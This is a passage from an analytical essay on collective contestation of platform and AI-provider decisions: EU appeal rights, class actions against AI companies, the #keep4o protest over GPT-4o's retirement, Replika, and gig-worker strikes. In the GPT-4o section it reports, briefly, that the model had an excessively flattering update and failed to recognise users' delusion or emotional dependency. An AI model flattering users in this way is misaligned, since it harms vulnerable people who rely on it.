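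It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the Commission will examine. The 159.1 million are users of its search function, and many conversations never search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but they leave open whether the Commission will accept this. They are more confident that vetted researchers will be able to request data on systemic risks, and that other researchers, including those at non-profits, will have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. This access could help users prove that a rule has a general effect, which the business owners who suspected Yelp's filter failed to do.

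Enforcement is slow, though. The Commission designated the shopping site Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risk from illegal products, according to PPC Land's timeline. OpenAI plans to keep GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary chat for less than a quarter of that time.

### Turning many cases into one complaint

An appeal about one account looks like a disagreement over one set of facts. But if 300 banned users compared their notices and found that 200 of them had lost their accounts under the same clause while testing their own software for security holes, the likely problem would be the clause or the software that enforces it. The group would need to keep records of failed appeals as well as successful ones, because a provider that rejects every such appeal is applying its rule consistently, and the group objects to the rule itself.

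Under Article 86 of the DSA, users can authorise a non-profit organisation to exercise their rights for them, and platforms must give priority to the Article 20 complaints it files. But sending hundreds of copies of a weak complaint can backfire, because Article 23 requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. Maynard found that platforms suspend far more people for bad appeals than for bad reports.

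Three civil society groups have used Article 21 to send Appeals Centre Europe large numbers of disputes over posts that platforms had left up after reports of hate speech. The groups were digiQ in Slovakia, the 'NEVER AGAIN' Association in Poland and Media Diversity Institute Global in Belgium. The Centre saw the content in more than 1,000 cases and disagreed with the platform in 68 percent of them. For digiQ, whose cases mostly concerned posts in Slovak, the figure was 84 percent.

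As far as the Centre knows, platforms implemented only a handful of those decisions. They rejected the rest or didn't answer, and most of the posts stayed online. The Centre makes no general findings about policy, but in March 2026 the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, where national regulators sit, invited it to contribute to a report on systemic risks, and it sent them examples from the three groups. Article 35 lists carrying out the decisions of bodies like the Centre as one way to reduce such risks, so a platform that ignores 1,000 decisions gives the regulator a reason to look at it, even though none of them was binding.

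These groups wanted platforms to enforce their existing rules. Their evidence worked because the Centre could compare each post with a published policy and find a breach. Pattern evidence is weaker when a group objects to the policy itself, because consistent enforcement doesn't prove that a policy is bad.

Groups can also skip the dispute body and complain to the national regulator that supervises digital services. Article 53 gives this right to users and to organisations that represent them, if they allege a breach of the Act. PPC Land reports that Germany's regulator acted on only 1.3 percent of complaints in its first year.

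Meta's Oversight Board was designed to draw general lessons from single cases. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set it up as an outside panel, and it began taking cases in October 2020. Its decision on a post binds Meta unless compliance would break the law. The Board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta may refuse but must answer in public. According to its annual report, the Board received more than a million appeals from users in 2021. It published 20 decisions, overturned Meta in 14 of them and made 86 recommendations.

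In October 2020 Instagram's software removed a Brazilian user's post about the symptoms of breast cancer because it showed nipples, although the policy made an exception for breast cancer awareness. Meta restored the post after the Oversight Board selected the case, one of its first, and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board ruled anyway and recommended better detection of text in images, so that posts like this one would go to a human reviewer. Meta adopted the change. If the case had ended when Meta restored the post, the software would have kept making the same mistake.

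The Board has also led Meta to change a rule. Meta used to remove the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", whenever a user applied it to someone on the company's list of dangerous individuals. In March 2024 the Board recommended ending this blanket ban, and in July Meta agreed to remove such posts only if they showed other signs of a link to violence. But Meta had asked for that opinion itself. Users can bring cases to the Board, which chooses the few it will hear. The appeals that OpenAI and Anthropic describe go back to the company, and nobody outside it reviews the policy along with the user's ban.

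The EU's AI Act adds two rights, but they do less for ordinary users than their names suggest. Since August 2, 2026, anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article doesn't entitle the complainant to a ruling. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model such as GPT have a separate right to complain to the Commission's AI Office about the model's provider.

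Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects them. Platform workers have further rights against automated management. In July 2026 an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules on high-risk uses such as lending and hiring to December 2, 2027, so the Article 86 right will probably apply to few decisions until then. Even afterwards, applicants will learn what part the system played in a decision but won't gain any power to change how it works. A chatbot's refusal to write a story is very unlikely to qualify for an explanation.

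Since June 2023, an EU directive has let approved consumer associations bring representative actions, in which they sue companies on behalf of consumers under a list of laws that now includes the DSA and the AI Act. An association can ask a court to order a company to stop a practice without proving that any particular consumer lost money. A provider that loses has to change what it does to everyone the order covers, so these actions reach the rule directly. The association must still identify a law that the provider has broken.

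One provision of EU consumer law seems especially relevant to withdrawn models. A company that changes a digital service during a contract needs a valid reason set out in that contract, and it must inform its customers. If the change makes the service worse for subscribers in more than a minor way, they can generally cancel free of charge within 30 days. An association could sue a provider that ignored these conditions. A provider that met them could still retire the model, and subscribers could cancel but not insist on keeping the old version.

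### Subscribers in American courts

In the United States, users have turned to class actions, in which a few named plaintiffs sue for everyone in the same position. *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026), filed on June 14, concerns the usage limits on Anthropic's most expensive consumer subscriptions, Max 5x and Max 20x. Karl Kahn, a customer in Washington, D.C., alleges that the plans deliver far less than the five and twenty times the usage their names suggest. His complaint mentions many other subscribers' frustration and calls Anthropic's website "a black box" on how the company calculates usage. The plans cost $100 and $200 a month, and Kahn wants refunds, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max*. Anthropic declined to comment. If Kahn proved every allegation, Anthropic might have to pay a great deal, but it could keep the limits and advertise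 them more accurately.

In a more ambitious suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California on September 18, 2026. They want to represent all paying US subscribers to these services. They argue that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that this makes subscriptions less valuable, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. They are suing under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade.

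The evidence is almost entirely public. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on a slowdown and suggesting that the government grant a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety talks. Leaders of the other three companies responded favourably the same day. OpenAI's Sam Altman then said that his company didn't need to wait for an exemption. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

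The plaintiffs will have to show that the competitors had an agreement and that it harmed subscribers. Competitors who reach the same view independently, without an agreement, don't break section 1. When Fortune and Stan reported on the case, it was still at the complaint stage, and the court had not decided whether it could proceed or whether the four plaintiffs could represent other subscribers.

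The suit is unusual because it could affect which models the companies offer and when. The plaintiffs seek three times their losses and an injunction, which could forbid the companies to coordinate their pace but couldn't easily make any one of them go faster. An injunction would also affect people who never joined the suit, including subscribers who would welcome a slowdown. The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Antitrust law can also restrict users or suppliers who want to bargain as a group.

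In an earlier case, ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, alleging that it weakened OpenAI by making the company use only Microsoft's cloud computing. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that the judge refused to send the dispute to private arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim. The refusal is encouraging for the current plaintiffs because companies often use arbitration clauses to keep customers out of court and make them bring complaints one by one. The dismissed claim concerned a different kind of arrangement, so the ruling doesn't decide the claim about a slowdown.

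People who have never used a system can sue as well. A class action against SpaceXAI and Stability AI, which began with three teenagers in Tennessee, alleges that the companies' tools were used to make sexually explicit images of children (Michigan Public, 2026). The plaintiffs added Stability AI as a defendant because, they say, the app on the perpetrator's phone relied on its image generator. A victory might force a company to change the restrictions on its future models, but it would do little about the Stability AI models already in circulation, because users can download them and remove the restrictions from their own copies.

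### Cohen and Suzor's case for collective contestability

*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) argues that groups should have formal ways to challenge AI companies' decisions. Companies promise to serve the public interest, but people disagree about what it requires, for example about how far a chatbot may go in political persuasion. Companies have tried to answer such questions by consulting the public. Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude, and Meta has run citizens' assemblies. But the company running the exercise chooses the participants and the topic, and may leave out the questions that matter most to its business. It also decides what to do with the result.

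Cohen and Suzor argue that, unlike consultation, outside opposition gives a company that expects it a reason to respond to people's interests, and gives people the company overlooks a way to raise theirs. Such opposition requires the ability to organise, power divided among several bodies that can check one another, and information from sources other than the company. They find that existing appeals mostly serve individuals. Class actions can serve many people at once, but they need a recognised legal claim and proof that the company caused the harm, and low expected damages can deter lawyers. Contracts rarely help, because providers promise little in their terms.

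The record since 2024 mostly supports them. Anthropic and OpenAI can reverse any number of bans without reconsidering a policy. Lack of information is also a serious obstacle, as the 7,378 default decisions show. But the three civil society groups did organise, and most of their successful cases still changed nothing on the platforms. They met the first of Cohen and Suzor's conditions but not the second, because no body with power over the platform had to act on the Centre's findings. A better right to file complaints together would probably, on its own, have led to more decisions that platforms ignored.

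It is less clear that a collective challenge serves the public interest. The plaintiffs in *Buist* are organised and have found a legal claim. They seek to represent paying subscribers, whose interest in faster progress may conflict with the interests of non-subscribers who fear its dangers. Cohen and Suzor recognise that companies already listen most to the groups that bring in revenue, so they want access to formal channels to be widely distributed. Wider access would bring more of the affected people into the dispute, but somebody would still have to decide between their competing interests.

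Cohen and Suzor's best example of a successful challenge is the one to Robodebt, a scheme under which the Australian government calculated welfare recipients' debts by averaging their annual income across the year. This produced false debts for people whose earnings varied. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The welfare department didn't appeal, and because the tribunal didn't publish those decisions, the department kept using the method on everyone else. When one woman challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department reduced it to zero, which left the court with nothing to decide. That November, in a second woman's case, the government finally conceded that such a debt was unlawful.

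By then recipients had campaigned on social media, journalists had covered the scheme for years, and the ombudsman and Senate committees had investigated it. A class action followed, and later a royal commission. Cohen and Suzor conclude that challengers need several channels at once, because each adds pressure to the others. Robodebt's opponents could also rely on a statute. Cohen and Suzor acknowledge that courts can intervene only where the law already limits what a company may do with AI. A provider that retires a popular model, or trains the next one to refuse more often, usually breaks no law.

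## Public protest by people who stay: the campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users who lose a model they like can rarely appeal and usually have no law to rely on, so they have to change the provider's mind. The people who campaigned for GPT-4o under the hashtag #keep4o changed OpenAI's mind in about a day in August 2025, but a bigger protest against the company failed six months later.

### August 2025: removal and return

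GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. OpenAI said it wanted to simplify ChatGPT by replacing a long menu of models with a single system that would switch between modes by itself. Users got no notice. Willison (2025) explains in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that the older models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5, and conversations begun with GPT-4o reopened in the new model. According to Wu, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy at the launch event.

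Users posted petitions and testimonials within hours. OpenAI staff were answering questions about the launch in a Reddit thread, where the loss of GPT-4o became the biggest complaint and unhappy users could see how many others agreed with them. Around noon Pacific time on August 8, Altman replied that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it".

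By August 12 GPT-4o was back by default for all paying users, but not for free users, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. According to Storyboard18's *'We hear you'* (2025), Altman said another withdrawn model, GPT-4.1, would return only if enough Plus subscribers wanted it. It came back that week as an optional extra.

OpenAI also admitted fault. In a post quoted by Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), Altman wrote that it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on for work. Turley called not keeping GPT-4o for a transitional period "a miss" (TechBriefly, 2025). On August 15, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too reserved.

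The protesters had won access to GPT-4o for subscribers, a promise of notice and a friendlier GPT-5, but no promise that GPT-4o would be kept. In his first reply, Altman had already treated its return as temporary and said what measure would decide its future.

### February 2026: retirement

Users kept pressing Altman, filling a livestreamed question session in late October with questions about GPT-4o. He said the model was harming some users but promised that paying adults would keep it, at least for now, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on February 13.

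OpenAI said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their work, such as creative projects, and preferred its conversational style. It said it had since used their feedback in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered controls for warmth and enthusiasm. According to the company, only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

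Even 0.1 percent of users could be a lot of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users, while the Journal thought it could be hundreds of thousands. The percentage is also a share of all users, including free users, who couldn't select GPT-4o. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the option. Even subscribers had to pick the model from a submenu for each new chat.

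The second protest was larger. In Wu's data, posts peaked around the retirement date. More than 20,000 people signed over half a dozen petitions, one of which called for Altman to be retired instead of the model. When Altman appeared on a live podcast a week before the retirement, the host said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat.

OpenAI kept to its planned date except for business, enterprise and education customers, who could use GPT-4o inside custom GPTs for another seven weeks, until April 3.

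### What the protesters wanted

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the first wave of protest through 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts made on X between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two researchers read every post. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Some posts did both, and more than half fit none of the study's ten categories. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another had used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice "a huge blow".

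Lai also tested whether people who complained of losing a choice tended to protest in the language of rights, such as consent or a say in decisions. Software searched the posts for set phrases and scored each from 0, for no mention of lost choice, to 3, for coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed". Rights language appeared in 30.6 percent of the posts scoring 2 or 3 and 14.9 percent of the others, a ratio of 2.05 (95 percent confidence interval 1.42 to 2.97). The ratio for the language of grief and friendship was only 1.12 (0.64 to 1.96), so there may have been no difference.

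The result for rights language depends on the 31 posts that scored 3, of which 16 used it. The 41 posts that scored 2 were no more likely to use it than posts with lower scores. Lai calls the jump at 3 suggestive because the group is so small. Accounts in the sample averaged almost four posts each, so the 31 posts may come from even fewer people. The two measures are also close in meaning, since someone who writes that a company "forced" a change on them is already complaining about a lack of consent.

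Lai describes the loss of choice as a catalyst that turned private grievances into collective protest. The data can't establish this, because every post in the sample already carried the protest's hashtag. A test would have to include users who lost GPT-4o and stayed silent.

Wu's study, which also covers the second wave, draws on 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model in the same family as the disputed one, classified the posts using Wu's written definitions. Of the posts with enough content to classify, 22,879, or 40 percent, gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. Of these, 37 percent cited trust or an ongoing relationship with the model, 31 percent its conversational style and the quality of its answers, 29 percent users' rights, 28 percent the lack of an equivalent replacement, and a quarter wider public or ethical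 concerns.

Wu also found 27,560 posts that made a specific demand. Fewer than half of these asked for access to GPT-4o. The shares below add up to more than 100 percent because a post could make several demands.

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| That the company disclose and explain major changes and take responsibility for them | 46% |
| Restored or continued access to GPT-4o | 42% |
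| An end to interventions in the model's behaviour, such as routing and safety restrictions | 21% |
| More control for users over which model they use | 20% |
| An end to portrayals of these users as addicted or deluded | 13% |
| Respect for the rights and welfare of users or of AI | 12% |
| Fair notice, time to migrate and adequate replacements | 12% |
| Long-term preservation, for example by releasing the model for people to run themselves | 4% |
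| Compensation or other redress | 1% |

OpenAI could have met several of these demands and still retired the model. It could have published fuller reasons, allowed a longer migration period, or preserved a fixed copy of the last version for developers. But demands for a fair transition and for preservation, which would have been the best fallbacks, were among the less common.

These percentages are provisional. On a test sample of 200 posts, the reasons a human researcher assigned agreed moderately to well with those assigned by a majority of five AI models. Wu has not yet run the same checks on the demands or the main subjects of posts. The average account posted about ten times, so frequent posters may heavily influence the percentages. Neither study can represent users who never posted.

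Only 2.3 percent of the classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives, such as a rival chatbot or access through the API. Lai also found few accounts of people moving elsewhere, and suggests that users who saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o felt they couldn't move it to another service. Sampling may explain some of this, because people who had switched to Google's Gemini would have little reason to keep posting #keep4o. Still, OpenAI would have seen much distress in these posts and little credible sign that users would leave.

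Some users who looked for an alternative remained OpenAI's customers. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes users who tried to recreate GPT-4o at home through the company's API. Four days after the retirement, OpenAI also removed the latest version of GPT-4o from the API.

### Why OpenAI gave way only once

Cost is an obvious explanation, but it is hard to check without figures for what GPT-4o cost to run. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* notes that every extra model needs support, testing and safety monitoring, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* adds that old models tie up scarce hardware. Cost certainly affected Altman's decision in August 2025 to restore GPT-4.5 only for the Pro plan, because that model needed so many chips.

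But OpenAI kept running GPT-4o for developers after both removals, so the model hadn't become too expensive to run at all. The savings had to come from no longer offering it in ChatGPT. The upkeep cost per user may have looked worse by February than in August because fewer people were using the model.

The number of paying users probably mattered more. At $20 a month, 100,000 subscribers bring in $2 million a month, and OpenAI would have lost all of that only if they had all cancelled. In August it had just taken the model away from everyone and couldn't yet know how many would leave. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) linked the reversal to people cancelling. OpenAI restored the model only for subscribers, which also suggests that it was thinking about revenue.

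The most devoted users can't have been numerous enough to decide the matter by themselves, though. According to Platformer, Altman told reporters in August that few people had intense relationships with particular models, and by then he had already given way. The first protest had also drawn people with other complaints. GPT-5's automatic switching had broken on launch day, which made the model seem much less intelligent than it was, and OpenAI soon raised the message limits. Once the company had dealt with these problems, people who mainly wanted a working chatbot had less reason to support a campaign for GPT-4o.

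OpenAI also influenced the usage figure it later cited by making GPT-5 the default, limiting GPT-4o to paying users and putting it in a submenu. Low use under those conditions is weak evidence of how many people would have chosen GPT-4o if it had been as easy to find as GPT-5.

The first protest benefited from surprising the company, which had no answer ready. Turley said he had not expected users to be so attached to GPT-4o. But before the January announcement, staff had worked on how to break the news to users they knew would be upset.

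A protest can also succeed when users have ample notice of a change. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI announced that in 30 days it would retire Standard Voice Mode, an older way of talking to ChatGPT aloud. The notice gave users time to object before they lost the feature. On September 9, just after the 30 days had passed, OpenAI said it would keep Standard Voice for the time being while it addressed complaints about the replacement.

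In that case OpenAI gave way because the replacement still fell short, and this also fits its account of GPT-4o. OpenAI soon agreed that the successor it had in August 2025 was too cold. By January 2026 it had GPT-5.2 and a set of personality controls. Many users denied that these were equivalent to GPT-4o, but OpenAI decided whether its replacement was good enough.

Safety's role in the retirement is harder to assess, because OpenAI's January announcement did not give it as a reason. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials cited it in internal meetings, saying they had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. A California judge had recently consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The plaintiffs' lawyers said the suits had forced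 the company to act.

Yet OpenAI already knew about the danger when it restored GPT-4o. It had withdrawn an excessively flattering update that April, and shortly before GPT-5's launch it had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency. It made that first concession anyway, but the lawsuits may have made a second one look riskier.

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested whether newer models were safer than GPT-4o. They ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and had an automated system score the 2,100 replies out of 10. Average empathy scores hardly differed, at 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. Crisis detection improved from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini. In a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection when the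 child was first disclosing it, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. GPT-5-mini was worse at staying within safe limits when users asked for advice, scoring 9.28 against GPT-4o's 9.70.

OpenAI therefore had a plausible safety reason to move vulnerable people to newer models, whether or not it acted on that reason. The experiment is less useful for judging the protesters' claim that GPT-4o's successors felt cold. A language model did the scoring, and the empathy scale may have missed the humour or rhythm users liked. The researchers also tested API models, including a small member of the GPT-5 family, rather than the versions subscribers compared in ChatGPT.

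One success and one failure can't isolate a single cause, but they rule out some explanations. OpenAI's awareness of harm is not enough to explain its refusal in February, because it was already aware in August. The two weeks' notice is not enough either, given what happened with Standard Voice. Falling use, a better replacement and legal pressure all favoured retirement by February, and the public evidence can't fully separate their effects.

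OpenAI retired GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, although the controversy over harm centred on GPT-4o. This suggests that OpenAI would probably have retired GPT-4o for low use even without the lawsuits, unless its users had given the company a strong reason to make an exception.

### Replika's partial reversal

Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, faced a similar revolt after it removed erotic roleplay, a selling point of the paid version, in February 2023. Users described the change as the death of their companion and felt betrayed by the company, according to a case study that Lai cites. In a Harvard Business School study cited by Keeman and Keeman, about 37 percent of Replika users described the chatbot as a partner.

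In late March, Luka let people who had joined before February 1 go back to the earlier version, but kept the new rule for everyone else.

Luka conceded even though it was also under pressure over safety. In early February, Italy's data protection authority had ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children. Luka depended on attached users far more than OpenAI did. They were a large part of its market, while OpenAI could lose every daily user of GPT-4o and still keep 99.9 percent of its users.

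### How the concessions weakened the campaign

Both companies restored what they had removed, but only for a limited group, and such groups tend to shrink. Replika's exception covered only people who had joined by a fixed date. New subscribers could use GPT-4o, but they encountered GPT-5 first and had to look for the older model. People who joined ChatGPT after August 2025 and never tried GPT-4o had no reason to miss it when OpenAI removed it.

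The people who still used GPT-4o were unusually committed. If all 20,000 petition signers used it daily, they made up a fifth of its users by the lowest estimate of 100,000, a very high turnout for any campaign. But OpenAI compared the model's users with everyone on ChatGPT, and by that measure the campaign would have looked tiny even if all of them had taken part. Altman had said on the second day that usage would decide the matter, so persuading other subscribers to select GPT-4o might have helped more than another petition. To double the reported share, at least 100,000 more people would have had to use the model each day.

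"Plenty of notice" was also too vague to be much use. The campaign could have asked for a specific number of days in August, while OpenAI was still apologising. The two weeks it got in February were better than no notice. OpenAI gave longer notice of two later retirements, but its announcement does not mention the protest. Users who accepted the replacements had to move again when OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 on March 11, 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 was one of the two models that OpenAI said their feedback had shaped.

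## Withdrawing work: strikes by platform workers and volunteers

People whose labour a system needs have leverage that ordinary customers lack. OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because it could withstand losing everyone who still used it. But a food delivery company can't operate for an evening without couriers, and a busy question-and-answer site soon fills with spam if its volunteer moderators stop work. While a subscriber who cancels takes away only one subscription, a courier who turns down an order delays a customer's dinner and a restaurant's sale, and can do the same again half an hour later.

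That leverage depends on how quickly the company can replace the people who stop working. DoorDash, the largest food delivery company in the United States, reported more than 6 million drivers in 2022, for about 32 million monthly customers. If a few hundred drivers stay home, the app offers their orders to others, possibly for more money. Drivers may therefore earn the most by working on the night of a strike, which makes the free-rider problem worse.

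### Organising people who never meet

A strike against an algorithm requires contact between workers, a loss large enough for the company to notice, and some protection from penalties. Hollywood's writers, who won limits on AI in their 2023 contract, had all three through their union. Couriers usually have to create these conditions themselves. They have no shared workplace and receive offers individually by phone, so they have organised in Facebook groups, on forums and, in China, on the messaging service WeChat. But contact alone isn't enough. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024), which examines how music fans coordinate to influence platforms, notes that many online campaigns fail because they skip necessary stages of organising, and that users often lack tools for acting together.

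The loss is easiest to notice when workers stop in one place at one time. Some Uber drivers have logged out together so that the software detects a shortage of cars and raises fares, then logged back in to collect the higher fares. Drivers did this in 2019 at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, where passengers arrive in groups and can't easily wait for another day. The tactic raises pay for one batch of rides but doesn't change the pricing rule.

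Older methods, such as strikes and public campaigns, have sometimes changed a platform's rules. When Deliveroo, a British delivery company, tried to replace hourly pay with a fee per delivery in parts of London in August 2016, riders struck for about a week, and the company agreed not to force the new system on riders who preferred the old one. In early 2019, workers for the grocery service Instacart objected that it was counting customers' tips towards the pay it had guaranteed them. They asked customers to tip 22 cents in the app and give the rest in cash. Instacart apologised, separated tips from its own contribution and repaid workers. The campaign had involved customers, and the company struggled to defend its use of their tips in public.

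Penalties are the hardest problem. US law typically treats platform workers as independent contractors, so they lack most of the protections employees have. *FareShare* (2025) describes deactivation, when a platform closes a worker's account, as firing by algorithm, and presents a tool that helps labour organisers calculate the wages a driver lost. The tool is useful mainly in the few places where the law lets drivers contest an unfair deactivation. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that nearly a third of the platform workers in a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and that nearly half of those were later cleared. Drivers in a dozen countries also told Human Rights Watch that they accepted rides they thought unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings.

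An algorithm can also penalize strikers without identifying them. Deliveroo's Italian system gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed earlier ones. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled this unlawful because the system treated riders who were sick or on strike like those who simply hadn't turned up. A company could introduce such a rule only to improve reliability, and strikers would still lose access to later shifts.

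### #DeclineNow and when refusing pays

In 2019 two DoorDash drivers, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, started a campaign called #DeclineNow. They had noticed that when a driver refused an order, the app seemed to offer it to someone else for slightly more money, often an extra 25 cents or so. They asked drivers to refuse everything below $7. Around that time, a campaign group called Working Washington collected pay data from more than 200 deliveries and found that nearly a third lost the driver money after basic expenses.

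A driver who refuses an order alone gains little, because the higher price goes to whoever sees the order next. If many drivers refuse it, the price keeps rising, and one of them may eventually earn the higher price. Whether that happens depends on how many drivers refuse and how many are waiting for work.

Suppose an area gets 60 orders an hour and each takes half an hour to deliver, so 30 drivers are enough. Each order initially pays $4 and costs the driver $3.60 in fuel and wear, for six miles at 60 cents a mile. The app offers it to a randomly chosen waiting driver and adds 25 cents after each refusal, and it may choose the same driver again. Members of the campaign refuse an order until it pays $7, which takes 12 refusals, and everyone else accepts the first offer they get.

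With exactly 30 drivers on the road, only one is free when an order arrives. If that driver belongs to the campaign, no one else can take the order, so the app raises the price until it reaches $7. Members and outsiders both make two deliveries an hour, but members clear $6.80 and outsiders 80 cents. Joining is worthwhile because outsiders don't benefit from the members' refusals.

With 50 drivers, about 20 are waiting at any time. An order reaches $7 only if the app picks members 13 times in a row. If a fraction q of the waiting drivers are members, the chance of this is

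q¹³,

which is about 25 percent when q is 0.9, and about one in 8,000 when q is one half. Otherwise an outsider takes the order at whatever price the refusals have produced. Outsiders are then busy for half an hour, though, which leaves more of the following orders to members. The table shows roughly what each group earns per hour after costs and before tips.

| Drivers on the road | Members of the campaign | A member earns | An outsider earns |
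|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | – | $0.80 |
| 30 | 15 | $6.80 | $0.80 |
| 50 | 0 | – | $0.50 |
| 50 | 25 | $2.00 | $2.70 |
| 50 | 40 | $3.50 | $3.20 |

When half of the 50 drivers join, everybody earns more than before, but those who stay out earn the most. A driver considering only next week's income would therefore let the others refuse orders. When 40 join, the members do better again, because ten outsiders can't take enough orders to bring the price down.

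Members could also reduce the number of drivers waiting. If the 40 members split into two shifts of 20, only 30 drivers would be on the road at once, including the ten outsiders. Each member would clear $6.80 an hour and earn about the same in six hours as in twelve hours without shifts. This takes more coordination than refusing low offers, which each driver can do alone. Drivers who need particular hours also might not be able to take part.

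This assumes that DoorDash keeps raising the price, customers wait through the refusals, and no new drivers arrive, none of which can be relied on. One person in a #DeclineNow group complained that the delivery companies constantly bring in new people who don't know any better and accept low offers. DoorDash also gave scheduling advantages to drivers who accepted at least 70 percent of offers, which someone holding out for $7 would struggle to do.

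There is some evidence that refusing low offers raises pay. In a test organised through a Facebook group, drivers who accepted every offer grossed $12.41 an hour and made $0.68 a mile, while those who refused low offers grossed $21.15 an hour and made $1.26 a mile. The drivers may have worked in different places or at different times, so the refusals may not explain the whole gap. In 2023 James Farrar, founder of the campaign group Worker Info Exchange, reported that the offer for a Deliveroo job rose from £6.04 to £9.20 after he had refused it for 90 minutes.

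The campaign got some drivers better-paid orders, but DoorDash didn't change how it set the opening price. Drivers therefore had to continue refusing low offers to keep getting better ones. Unlike the Instacart workers, they didn't need the company to concede anything, so they had no concession to rely on.

### Turkopticon and the limits of shared information

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had even less contact with each other than couriers did. Businesses and researchers, called requesters, use this marketplace to post small tasks, such as labelling a photograph, for anyone to do at home. Amazon lets a requester reject finished work and keep it without paying. A rejection also lowers the worker's approval rate, and many requesters accept only workers with a high rate. Requesters could see a worker's record, but Amazon gave workers no way to see a requester's.

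Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built Turkopticon to correct this. Workers installed it in their browsers and rated requesters on pay, fairness, promptness and communication. The ratings appeared beside the tasks on Amazon's pages. A worker who had lost a day's pay to an unjust rejection could warn thousands of others. A later site, TurkerView, offered similar ratings.

Turkopticon's ratings worked without any agreement to strike. Workers avoided bad requesters out of self-interest, and those requesters lost labour as if workers had organised a boycott. But newcomers who hadn't installed the extension would still take the jobs. Amazon kept the rule that let requesters reject work without paying for it, so Turkopticon mainly helped workers avoid the requesters who abused that rule.

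In 2014 workers and researchers started Dynamo, a site where Mechanical Turk workers could propose campaigns and vote on them. They sent letters to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and wrote guidelines for academic requesters that included a minimum rate of pay. Many academics signed the guidelines. To keep outsiders off the site while letting workers stay anonymous, Dynamo had new members complete a task on Mechanical Turk. This check depended on Amazon's platform, so when Amazon closed the account that posted the tasks, it became hard for new people to join.

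### The EU's rules on automated management

Several articles of the European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, address the obstacles that these campaigns met. Article 20 requires platforms to give workers a private way to contact one another and their representatives, and forbids platforms to monitor it. Article 7 bars platforms from using automated systems to process private conversations or information about a worker's emotional state, and from using personal data to predict whether someone will exercise the right to collective action.

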